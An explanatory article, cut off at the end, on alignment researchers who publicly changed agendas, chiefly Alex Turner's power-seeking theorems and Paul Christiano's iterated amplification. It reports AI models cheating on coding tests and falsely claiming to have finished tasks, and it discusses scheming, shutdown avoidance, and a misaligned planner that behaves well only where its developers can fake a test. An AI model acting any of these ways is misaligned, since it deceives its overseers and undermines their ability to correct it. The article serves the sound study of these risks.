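# Alignment researchers who publicly changed their research agendas, and the reasons they gave

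## What a change of agenda is, and how to tell what caused it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Researchers organise this work into agendas, each based on a view of what could go wrong and how to prevent it. Some have publicly given up an agenda and explained why. The best-documented cases include those of Alex Turner, Paul Christiano, the non-profit laboratory Redwood Research, a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. The question in each case is whether the change came from experimental results, argument, or something outside the research.

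### What alignment research tries to do

A common definition of alignment covers an AI system's goals and values as well as its behaviour. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that scientists still mostly do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. Much current work therefore has the narrower aim of "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

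Even the narrower aim is hard, because developers train a modern system rather than write its behaviour line by line. They build a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected computing units, and adjust the strengths of the connections (the weights) until the network produces good outputs on example data. The activations are the numbers the units produce while the network processes a particular input. Weights normally stay fixed after training, but activations differ with every input, so researchers often look at activations to learn what a network computes on the way to an answer.

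A language model is a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text, usually to predict how the text continues. It can then answer questions, translate or write code. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, to fit it to a task or change how it behaves.

Reinforcement learning trains a system using scores instead of example answers. The system tries something, a reward function turns the result into a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A reward function for a self-driving car might add points for progress along the route and subtract many points for a collision. The car's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as whether to brake for an obstacle or steer around it. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, so the car will drive well only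 if the reward function captures good driving.

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) define the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used in training. Their main example is a car that learns by imitating human drivers. Training penalises the network for giving a low probability to what the human did. On a wide road people drift slightly left or right, and a network that predicts the drift a little better improves its score on nearly every scene. Hazards are much rarer. Suppose, with invented figures, that one scene in ten thousand contains a hazard, which the human driver always avoids. A network that gives even odds to hitting it gets a penalty of about 0.69 on that scene (the negative logarithm of one half), or 0.00007 averaged over all scenes. An improvement of 0.001 on ordinary scenes outweighs that about fourteen times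 over, so a network can score better overall even though it drives more dangerously.

Training can go wrong even when the score is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place. Going there had always got it the coin during training, so the training did not distinguish between the two goals.

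### Why there are many agendas and few direct tests

Alignment researchers have proposed a growing number of remedies for different failures. *Methodology*, a page from the annual Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, explains how the survey sorted a year's public work, up to November 2025, into about 70 agendas. It acknowledges that an agenda may be held together by a shared method, a shared aim "or something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Another page of the survey, *Orthodox Problems* (2025), links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and only six to corrigibility, the problem of building a system that does not resist shutdown or modification.

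Agendas also depend on assumptions about what future AI will be like. Steering, for instance, changes what a language model does by altering its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's entry on steering, *Inference-time* (2025), lists many assumptions behind the work, including that language models might scale up to general intelligence, that progress will be fairly smooth, that models will not easily deceive people without practice, and that alignment is a superficial feature of a model. Someone who stops believing one of these has a reason to leave steering even if every steering experiment so far has worked.

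For understanding why people leave, a stricter definition than the survey's is useful. A research agenda is a line of work with a stated problem, a preferred method and a reason to think that success would make AI safer. The proposal that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make has all of these. Their problem is the gap between objective and proxy. Their method is to replace the single training score with a large collection of requirements, such as stopping fully at stop signs or avoiding collisions in hazardous scenes. Each requirement has its own error measure $\ell$, its own distribution of situations $D$ and its own threshold $\tau$ for acceptable error. They look for a model $h$ that minimises

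$$P_{(\ell,D,\tau)\sim T}\left(E_{x\sim D}\,\ell(h,x) > \tau\right),$$

the probability that the model fails a requirement drawn at random from the whole population of requirements, $T$. The reason for hope is that a model which also meets requirements it never met in training has probably picked up more than the letter of the training ones.

They also work out how much data this check needs. Their simplest estimator measures how far success on the training requirements overstates success on the whole population. If each requirement's violation score lies between 0 and 1, estimating that gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 3,506 fresh requirements and about 70,000 examples by their formula, which is feasible. But the guarantee covers only requirements that somebody can write down and sample, and nobody can sample situations that will arise only with much more capable systems. They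 also leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people want.

Testing those systems directly would mean giving the AI an opportunity to do serious harm and watching whether it took it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, make this point in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Their main worry is about handing alignment research over to AI agents, but human researchers face the same difficulty. Both have to work with proxies: honesty tests, experiments on models with a deliberately implanted flaw, detectors that read activations, and trials of a technique on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply for a system that does not exist yet. Elsewhere in science, a later experiment or ordinary use usually exposes a bad judgement, but in alignment it might not come to light until a misaligned system is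 already in use.

The field still has some data. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own measurements on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports gains on ten measurable failures of current models, but acknowledges that the measurements are only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment and that nobody checked whether the gains survive extensive further reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use. When a model recognises a test, the result is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

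Researchers nearly always need a further argument to apply an experimental result in alignment to real use, and to models stronger than today's. So two researchers can accept the same result and disagree about whether it should end an agenda.

### What counts as a change of agenda

A change of agenda is a public statement that a researcher or group has dropped or demoted an agenda, followed by different work. The statement is necessary because without it there is no stated reason to examine. The survey behind *Methodology* has a "Graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive, which shows that work on them stopped but not why. A survey's labels can also change when the research hasn't. In 2025 the compilers replaced their top-level division between "control" and "understanding" with one between "black-box" and "white-box" work, and they describe the whole classification as specific to that year.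 The different work is necessary because a statement alone only announces a change.

Researchers may drop a method but keep working on the same problem. For example, someone who no longer expects to find signs of dishonesty in a language model's activations, but still wants to catch its dishonest answers, will look for another method.

Demotion is harder to see and easier to misreport. The group keeps the method but gives it fewer people or less time. A method can work as well as it did last year and lose its place because something else looks more promising. A summary can blur the difference between "we are giving this lower priority" and "this does not work." Bowkis and colleagues include dividing resources between research directions among the tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement goes systematically wrong, so a demotion deserves as much scrutiny as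 an abandonment.

Leaving technical work altogether for government policy or public campaigning usually involves a larger claim, perhaps that no technical method will be ready in time. A failed experiment with one method cannot establish that, and even a successful one might not refute it.

### Five kinds of reason

The following example is invented. A group trains a detector on a language model's activations to catch dishonest answers.

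A group building a detector for a model's dishonest answers might end the project because of its own experiments, if the detector catches nine in ten dishonest answers about geography but does no better than chance on medicine. It might also end the project because a rival laboratory shows that asking the model one follow-up question catches more dishonest answers than any detector. Both count as evidence, meaning results of experiments or observations of real systems, but they deserve separate treatment. When its own experiments fail, the group knows whether the cause was a bad idea or a software bug and a small budget, but it also has years of effort to defend. It has less to defend when the result is a rival's, and it knows less about how the experiments were done.

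An argument can change a researcher's agenda without new data, by offering a counterexample or exposing a hidden assumption. For example, a colleague might point out that researchers had told the model to give every dishonest answer used to train a dishonesty detector, so the detector may be responding to the instruction rather than to dishonesty.

A change of circumstances is a shift in the world outside the research, such as faster AI progress, new funding or a political opening. For example, a group might change its agenda because it now expects dangerous systems within two years and its detector will take five years to develop. Personal reasons include health, boredom, quarrels and better offers. For instance, the group's leader might be worn out and want to live nearer her parents.

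News of AI progress also comes from experiments, so we need a rule for separating evidence from changes in circumstances. A finding is evidence if it bears on whether the method works or its assumptions hold, and a change in circumstances if it bears on how much time, money or access anyone has to make the method work, or on how much the work is needed. The 2026 revision of the Singapore document contains both. Casper and colleagues gave societal resilience (preparing society for AI failures and misuse) its own section because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough, which is evidence about prevention. They also put new stress on safeguards for models that anyone can download, in part because those models had come within an estimated 3 to 12 months of the most advanced ones, which is a change in circumstances. Nobody dropped an agenda in either case, but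 the same rule applies to the reasons.

### Three tests of a stated reason

The reason a researcher gives for changing agendas can be sincere, and even correct, without being what caused the change. Failed experiments are more comfortable to write about publicly than exhaustion or a funder's loss of interest. The operative reason is the one without which the researcher would have continued the work. Outsiders cannot observe it, but they can look for evidence of it in the public record by asking three questions.

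A stated reason is stronger evidence if it was given before the work stopped. If the invented group publishes its doubts while the experiments are still running, we know the reason existed while the decision was still open. An explanation written a year after the last experiment may be accurate, but its author knows how things turned out and has had time to find a tidy account. A late statement should lower confidence only a little, though, because most people explain a decision only after making it. Progress reports and old comment threads can restore some of that confidence.

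The cause of a change is easier to identify if the group named a criterion for stopping in advance, such as "We stop if the detector misses more than one dishonest answer in ten on an unfamiliar topic." If the detector fails that test and the group stops, the failure explains most of the decision. If the group stops before running the test, something else caused it to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take a similar precaution with models. They set a threshold for each requirement and freeze the model before evaluation, and a surplus on one requirement cannot make up for failure on another. A research group with no threshold can nearly always point to some result that went well. Exploratory research seldom starts with a stopping rule, though, so the absence of one is weak evidence of anything.

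One test of whether a reason caused a change of agenda is whether the same reason was available earlier without effect. If critics published an objection in 2019 and the researcher carried on until 2023, the objection may justify leaving but cannot by itself explain the date. An experiment may have made the objection more convincing, or funding may have run out. The researcher may also have taken four years to see the objection's force, which this test cannot rule out. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, although they lacked supporting evidence for it. Few physicists changed their minds because of that lack of evidence. On Bowkis and colleagues' account, it took Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 for the field to give up the idea. The eighteen years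 between the two suggest that even a famous negative result was not enough until physicists had another theory to adopt.

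## Alex Turner and the power-seeking theorems

As a doctoral student at Oregon State University, Alex Turner spent about two and a half years proving theorems about when an AI system would seek power. While he was still working on them, another researcher publicly put the main objection to him. He rejected it then but later found it persuasive. In October 2024 Turner, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the best-known paper from that work.

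Turner's theorems address an old worry that machines with very different goals might all seek some of the same things, such as money or staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. For example, a machine that sorts mail and one that searches for new drugs will both fail if somebody switches them off. Sceptics replied that the worry attributes human drives to machines that need not have any. Turner thought mathematics could settle part of the dispute, and an interview with him on the podcast AXRP (2021) introduced the work as a way to judge how likely AI disaster scenarios are and how to prevent them.

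### What the theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; NeurIPS 2021) uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. Such a process has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every state, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward that an agent starting in state $s$ can expect to collect.

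They defined the power of a state as an agent's average ability, starting from there, to do well on many different reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb E$ is the average over reward functions drawn from a distribution $\mathcal D$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't influence. The factor in front turns the sum over future steps into an average per step, so if every reward lies between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

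Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown. The other leads to a hallway, where the agent can choose among three other permanent end states. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. As the discount rate approaches 1, only the final state matters, so the optimal policy leads to whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown with probability 3/4.

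The POWER of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of one uniform draw. The POWER of the hallway is the expected maximum of three draws, which is also 3/4. The probability of avoiding shutdown and the POWER of the hallway are different quantities, but with uniform draws and $n$ end states both equal $n/(n+1)$. For an agent that cared only about the next state, the probability of avoiding shutdown would fall to 1/2, because it would compare only the rewards for shutdown and the hallway.

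Turner and colleagues replaced the assumption that reward functions are drawn uniformly at random with an argument from symmetry. A result that relied on that assumption would not be worth much, because nobody chooses reward functions that way. For example, a reward function might give 0.9 to shutdown and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 to the three end states. Those four numbers can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 0.9 in 6 of them, and one of the other states gets it in 18. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an option if, for every reward function, at least as many of its reshuffled versions favour that option as oppose it.

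The proof requires an environment in which, once the states are relabelled, the second door offers a copy of the first door's options and perhaps more. Swapping the labels then pairs each reward function that favours the first door with a different one that favours the second. Reward functions that favour the door with fewer options can therefore never be a majority.

One version of the result holds at every discount rate but requires an exact copy of this kind, which few environments contain. The main theorem applies much more widely. It covers agents that maximise long-run average reward, which tend to end up in the larger of two matching sets of final states or loops. So for most reward functions, these agents do not end up in any one particular permanent state, and models of reinforcement learning often represent shutdown as such a state. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single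 "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes within reach, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

Even in this model, acting optimally does not always mean seeking power. Turner and colleagues built a small environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, so for most reward functions it is not optimal to go to the more powerful state.

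"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also cautions that trained policies are rarely optimal, that designers try to choose good reward functions, and that its results do not prove superintelligent systems will seek power. Turner and his coauthors still expected the main conclusions to apply to real machines, and they conjectured that optimal policies would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

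### Removing the assumption of optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. It covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and leads to an outcome. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if reshuffling the setting can turn a choice from the first set into a choice from the second. If every setting that leads to shutdown has $n$ reshuffled versions that lead to survival, and no two shutdown settings share any of them, then survival settings outnumber shutdown settings by at least $n$ to 1. The earlier theorems had guaranteed only that there were at least as many survival settings as shutdown settings.

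The Pac-Man example has three outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to them. Four put the 10 on a fruit and two put it on death, which gives the ratio of 2 to 1. The theorem can apply even if the agent doesn't maximise anything. An agent that picks its final state at random satisfies the condition, as does a simple learner that tries actions and then repeats whichever seemed best. An agent that always does the same thing, whatever its setting, doesn't satisfy it.

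Turner and Tadepalli illustrated what this means for learning algorithms with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard because rewards are so rare. The 2015 algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever its reward function. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, probably explores well enough for the reward function to send it almost anywhere. They speculated that better training methods are generally more retargetable and will therefore produce stronger tendencies to seek power. On this view, the agents of 2022 were harmless because they could not yet learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown.

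A small difference in wording suggests that Turner's views were already changing. In the abstract of the version of this paper in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he concedes that agents will not be "perfectly optimal". In the separate paper, Turner and Tadepalli make a much larger concession, that trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal". They add in a footnote that reward functions describe a trained agent's goals only loosely, and cite *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay Turner had written that year.

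### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, had criticised the approach earlier in an online comment thread. Turner had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent develops. Training on a random reward function would probably produce such goals in an agent that was already intelligent and could make long-term plans but had no goals yet. A newly initialised neural network would more likely get stuck in a mediocre habit and never form anything like a goal. Developers start with a new network and choose its rewards during training, so they might end up with intelligent systems that lack large-scale ambition.

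Ngo then argued that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. He wrote that the best arrangement of neurons for human reproduction would probably have people born knowing enormous amounts, but that this doesn't help predict how people behave.

Turner disagreed. He said researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge on an optimal policy, so they should understand what the optimum looks like even if no agent reaches it. He compared his models to the spherical cow in the physicist's joke, and argued that someone who starts with the sphere and then adds the differences that matter will do better than someone who refuses to think about spheres. Ngo countered that the convergence proofs cover almost none of the methods people use with neural networks. He thought Turner had in effect given the cow infinite mass, so that what looked like the cow rolling downhill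 was the hill falling into a black hole. He also compared an optimal policy in a small model to a cheat sheet, which resembles skill only in very simple cases.

Turner's better answer was that if most goals are easier to achieve without being shut down, and ordinary people can see that, then a highly intelligent agent can see it too, even if it is far from optimal. Ngo replied that the goals an agent might learn are a very different set from the reward functions someone might write down, and that training might easily produce agents that follow rules and only rarely produce agents that plan towards outcomes. Rule-followers could do well on almost any reward function and still not seek power. Turner accepted that this was an important consideration but remained "highly skeptical" that his idealised theory made anyone's reasoning worse.

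Turner later added a note to one of his old comments, writing that Ngo had been very right and that failing to listen was "a serious error and made my work way less impactful". He still thought the theorems showed something interesting about agents that pursue goals inside their own model of the world.

The thread must be later than the first theorems, which Turner began in autumn 2019 and released that December. It is almost certainly earlier than June 2022, since Turner refers in it to a future theory of suboptimal agents. The note is undated, but its distinction between a reward function and an agent's internal goals matches what he was writing from 2022 onwards. The gap between the thread and the note could therefore be anything from months to several years. In that time Turner published the generalisation to suboptimal agents, which answers Ngo's complaint about optimality but not his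 point about learned goals. Ngo's objection can therefore justify the change but does not explain its timing.

### Why a reward function is not automatically a goal

By Turner's account, he and a collaborator, Quintin Pope, went back over the classic arguments for AI risk in early 2022 and found what they considered glaring problems. He mentions no experiment. *Reward is not the optimization target* came out of that period, and its argument starts from how reinforcement learning changes a network. In the simplest version, the change in the weights $\theta$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ is

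$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability the network gave to that action, $\eta$ is a step size, and the advantage $A$ measures how much better than expected things went. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Reward enters this equation only through the advantage, which sets the size and direction of the change. The equation doesn't require the network to represent reward, let alone pursue it. What a trained network pursues depends on which of its internal computations the updates happened to strengthen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a simple example, in which an agent kept going to where the coin used to be.

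This problem is separate from the one about optimality and would remain even if every trained agent were perfectly optimal for the goal it had learned. The theorems count reward functions, and the goals that training produces might be a different set with different frequencies. If so, the 3/4 in the door example would not indicate how many trained agents avoid shutdown. To connect reward functions to learned goals, Turner and Tadepalli suggested that different reward functions would probably train different internal goals into an agent, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would alter their priorities, but they labelled this speculation.

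The argument shows only that training does not guarantee an agent that pursues reward. An agent could still come to pursue reward, or power, for other reasons.

### What Turner disowned and what he kept

In March 2024 Turner published a memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, in which he blamed much confusion in the field on the idea that reinforcement learning creates reward maximisers. He wrote that because of this idea he had "misdirected thousands of hours" proving power-seeking theorems. He also quoted a passage from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a founding text of the field, and called it nonsense.

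In the memo, Turner mainly criticised a reason Joe Carlsmith had set out in a report for expecting scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Many different goals would lead a schemer to perform well in training, while a non-scheming model needs fairly specific goals, so training is more likely to find a schemer. Turner answered with a parallel that Pope and Nora Belrose had drawn. Researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems, each with 19,999 possible answers, and nearly every function that fits the 992 examples gets almost all the other problems wrong. Counting functions would therefore suggest that the network will fail on new sums, but networks trained this way do generalise. Counting predicts little because training does not pick evenly from all the functions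 that fit.

Turner applied the same criticism to himself, writing in a footnote that he was "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and citing his two papers. That is slightly harsh on the papers. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged the weak assumption from the start, noting in a footnote that people might be more likely to specify some of the reshuffled reward functions than others. He later changed his opinion of how much the assumption weakened the argument.

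Evan Hubinger, who takes scheming seriously, replied that his own counting arguments counted settings of a network's weights or relied on an abstract measure of simplicity, and had never been about functions. A few days later, Turner added a rejoinder to his memo, saying that Hubinger agrees nobody understands the space of weights well enough to make the count, so the repaired argument cannot yet give an answer. But then nobody can use the count to show that scheming is improbable either. Turner mostly kept to the narrower claim that one popular argument provides no evidence, though he also wrote that without it the probability of scheming "plummets substantially". That is true only for someone who had expected scheming because of the counting argument.

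The memo also leaves out systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous, so it is less reassuring the more a developer relies on such training. A commenter asked about general-purpose AIs trained with very long reinforcement learning on realistic tasks, scored by outcome, until they pursue outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", because training for agency might well produce it, but he did not think disaster would follow by default.

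In his October 2024 reflections, Turner wrote that he felt conflicted. He was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis and of having made vague ideas precise, but the papers treated reward as the agent's goal. He considered retracting *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to stop it misleading people into thinking that optimal policies help forecast what reinforcement learning will produce. He no longer used the theorems as forecasts of trained systems, but he found no error in the proofs and still thought they might apply to an AI that actually plans towards goals inside its own model of the world.

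Argument seems to have driven this change. He gave the reason in 2022, in the same paper that extended the theorems, so he did not invent it afterwards to justify the change. Graduation may also explain the timing. He finished his thesis in June 2022, and by his own chronology the work on power-seeking ended that month, as did his other doctoral project, on keeping AI systems from causing side effects. Doctoral students often change subject when they graduate. But he had begun the work that replaced the theorems in February, four months earlier, and although graduation may explain when he stopped proving theorems, it does not explain why he wished one of the papers gone.

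### Thorstad's critique and the replies

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) was published the month after Turner wrote his reflections, so it cannot have prompted them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) makes the case at length. Thorstad supposes for the sake of argument that AI systems have goals and asks what the theorems would then show, without relying on Turner's point about reward.

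Thorstad thinks the power-seeking theorems show less than the case for catastrophe needs. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems will want power badly enough to disempower humanity for it. The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent might keep its options open for a benign purpose, such as saving the whales.

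Thorstad also shows how much the counting depends on the way someone draws the model. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Once Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. In the example with the two doors, if the first door leads to nine permanent sleep states instead of a single shutdown state, the probability that the agent avoids that door falls from 3/4 to 3/12, or 1/4. If we accept this result, adding sleep states is an easy way to make AI safe. Someone might object that a sensible agent would see all the sleep states as much the same, but that objection depends on what the agent values, not on how many states there are. Thorstad sympathises with the objection, and points out that it undermines the original argument about shutdown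 just as much.

Thorstad's last criticism is close to Turner's own. He argues that although most reshuffled versions of an agent's values would favour avoiding shutdown, this tells us little about the agent unless it could easily have ended up with those values. He uses himself as an example, valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who would rather rob her, but he could not easily have become that person, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of available crimes does not make him more likely to commit a crime.

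His case that AI systems will turn out well is less convincing. Part of his evidence is a chat in which he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it declined for the right moral reasons. The chat shows that the model can recognise a bad plan when somebody describes one, but it is little evidence of what a system will do during a long task with nobody watching.

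Some researchers who still expect power-seeking answer that the theory was always about agents much more capable than today's, so the behaviour of current models can't refute it. Turner and Tadepalli had said much the same in 2022. The reply is fair, but it would apply however current models behaved, so it can't be a reason to believe the theory.

Turner returned to the subject in 2026 with a post called *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, in which "psychology" means the way an AI makes its decisions. A commenter objected that if most programs capable of building a mind-uploading device would also kill humanity, that alone would be a compelling opening claim in a discussion of AI risk. Turner disagreed in part. He replied that nobody is entitled to say the danger lies in the space of possible programs itself, regardless of how people generate programs from it. He accepted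 that how much the AI's psychology explains depends on the task and on how much harder the task is to do safely. He has not dismissed the dangerous case, and in another comment he works out how a misaligned planner would get round realistic safety tests. It would behave well in any situation its developers could fake and misbehave only in situations they could not.

### Do trained models seek reward?

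In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner made the falsifiable claim that there was "not a single case" in which reinforcement learning had produced an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward. Later models have behaved in ways that look like this, such as Claude Opus 4.7's cheating on coding tests, which Bowkis and colleagues cite.

Whether this counts against him depends on why the model cheats. Turner's memo discusses an experiment in which an OpenAI agent learned to drive a boat in circles in a racing game. Circling scored points, so training directly reinforced it, and the agent needed no notion of a score. The worry about future systems is instead that an AI will work out what its score depends on and pursue the score by means that training never reinforced. A coding model may cheat because cheating sometimes passed the tests during training and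 was reinforced, as circling was for the boat, or it may have learned something more general, such as "satisfy whatever is checking the work". The measured cheating is compatible with both explanations.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving a model a scoring system unlike any it met in training and checking whether the model abandons its task to exploit the system. If it did so reliably, Turner's "not a single case" would no longer hold. His 2022 argument would still stand, because it claimed only that training does not guarantee reward-seeking. The result would not automatically vindicate the theorems either. An agent that wants a high score has one particular goal, and a count over all possible reward functions cannot show whether that goal favours resisting shutdown.

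### From shard theory to experiments

Turner's second change had different causes. The work he began with Pope in February 2022 became shard theory, an attempt to describe what learned goals are like if they are not copies of the reward function. A network learns to recognise features of its situation, and training attaches influences on behaviour to those features. Each influence is a "shard", and behaviour comes from whichever shards are active. Turner's example is a man who cares more about his friend Bill when Bill is in the room, because the habits of caring formed mostly in Bill's presence. Under this theory, an AI might not need perfect values if its decent shards have enough influence on its behaviour.

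At the end of 2022, Turner left this theoretical work for experiments, and he gave three reasons. AI was moving fast and he wanted to have a concrete effect. He was emotionally tired of arguing with people on LessWrong, the forum where much alignment research appears. Andrew Critch, a co-author of the 2021 paper, had also persuaded him that arguing online achieves little, and that he could win people over by doing something they can't do and then explaining how. None of these reasons is an experimental result. The first is a change of circumstances, the second is personal, and the third is an argument about how to convince people, which has no bearing on whether shard theory is true.

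In October 2024 Turner still considered the theory "broadly correct", but he regretted how he had presented it. He wished he had called it a frame instead of a theory, and had set out its claims as separate propositions that others could criticise. The lack of definite claims matters for judging his change of agenda, because it left little for an experiment to refute.

The experiments started with an existing small network trained to steer a mouse through a maze towards cheese. Turner and his collaborators expected to find several goals that switched on in different situations, and they reported finding them. They also found a single activation that could redirect the mouse. Setting it to +5.5 often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. Both results fit shard theory, but they came from one small network, and the researchers were looking for them.

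In January 2023 Turner tried a simpler method. He took the network's activations with the cheese in the maze, subtracted its activations with the cheese removed, and called the difference the "cheese vector". When he subtracted this vector from the activations as the network ran, the mouse ignored the cheese. After seeing this work in only a few mazes, he wrote that he was 60% confident the technique would be a big deal for language models. His team then applied it to GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model. They added the difference between its activations on "Love" and on "Hate" as it generated text, which changed what it wrote. Dozens of papers on such steering vectors followed in 2023 and 2024.

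Turner claimed credit for the forecast after Anthropic released a version of its model Claude whose altered activations made it constantly bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. The forecast is hard to score because he set no threshold for "a big deal". If he meant that many researchers would take up the method, he was right. In a test of steering's practical value at Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried to use it to raise the benchmark scores of Gemini, the company's main language model, and got a negative result. This counts against the hope that steering would be a general way to improve a strong model, but it doesn't contradict the earlier findings, since pushing a model's tone towards "Love" is a different task from making its answers more accurate.

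In November 2024 he moved on to consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains an irrelevant cue, such as a hint about which answer the user prefers. In his own account of these years, he does not connect the move with the Gemini result. One version of the method still works on activations, training the model to make its activations on the prompt with the cue match those on the prompt without it.

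## Paul Christiano: from iterated amplification to eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano is best known in alignment for iterated amplification, a plan for training AI systems to answer questions that no human can answer or check. According to AXRP, he finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit where he worked mainly on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer.

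Shortly before he moved, Christiano and a colleague wrote up experiments that had exposed a serious weakness in amplification. By his own account, he had already come to think in early 2018 that the plan needed something more, and he never quite gave it up.

### How iterated amplification works

Training a model on human feedback requires a human who can tell good answers from bad ones. Christiano's idea was to give that human help from copies of the model. A person takes a question that is too hard for the current model and splits it into parts. Copies of the model answer the parts, and the person assembles the full answer. This is amplification. Developers then train a new model to give the same answer directly, without the splitting, which is called distillation. The new model replaces the old one and the cycle starts again. If $H$ is the person and $M_k$ the model after $k$ rounds, then

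$$M_{k+1}=\mathrm{Distil}\big(\mathrm{Amplify}(H,M_k)\big).$$

To invent an example, suppose the first model can handle only one page of text, and a person wants to know whether a 16-page lease allows the landlord to raise the rent twice in a year. In the first round, the person practises on four-page documents, giving one page to each of four copies of the model, and the next model learns to handle four pages by itself. In the second round, four copies of that model cover the whole lease. One reports that page 3 allows a rise every January, another reports that page 11 allows a rise after building work, and the other two find nothing. The person can now answer yes without having read the lease. If every round worked this well, the model could handle over a million pages after ten rounds.

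The plan assumes that people could reach nearly any worthwhile answer through a large enough tree of small questions, each of which a person can understand. Researchers call this the factored cognition hypothesis. Even the lease example poses some difficulty for it. If page 2 defines "rent" in an unusual way, nobody can make sense of the report on page 11 until someone thinks to ask about definitions.

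The plan never relied on imitation alone. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), written by another researcher and endorsed by Christiano, calls the belief that it did a common misconception. Each new model should be stronger than the old one but weaker than a person working with many copies of the old one. That team can therefore audit the new model by questioning it in depth about randomly chosen actions and penalising it heavily for any sign of subversion. Teams can also be more reliable than their members. If each copy is right 80% of the time, a majority of five copies is right 94% of the time, provided their mistakes are independent, which is a strong assumption for copies of the same model.

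The FAQ also listed open problems. One was that well-meaning agents might not act well as a team. For example, one group, asked to raise YouTube's revenue, might set the subgoal of getting more views, and another might meet it by counting every view three times. Another problem was that no one knew how to get a model to describe its reasoning in a way people could understand. According to the FAQ, Christiano was working on this problem more than any other part of the plan. It is close to the problem ARC took up three years later.

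### Knowledge that no smaller question reaches

In November 2021, someone asked on a forum whether anybody was still pursuing iterated amplification. Christiano replied that it was still a plausible way to train superhuman systems but had limits. One was that a model can have knowledge that no way of breaking questions into smaller ones will uncover. He had called this "inaccessible information" in 2020.

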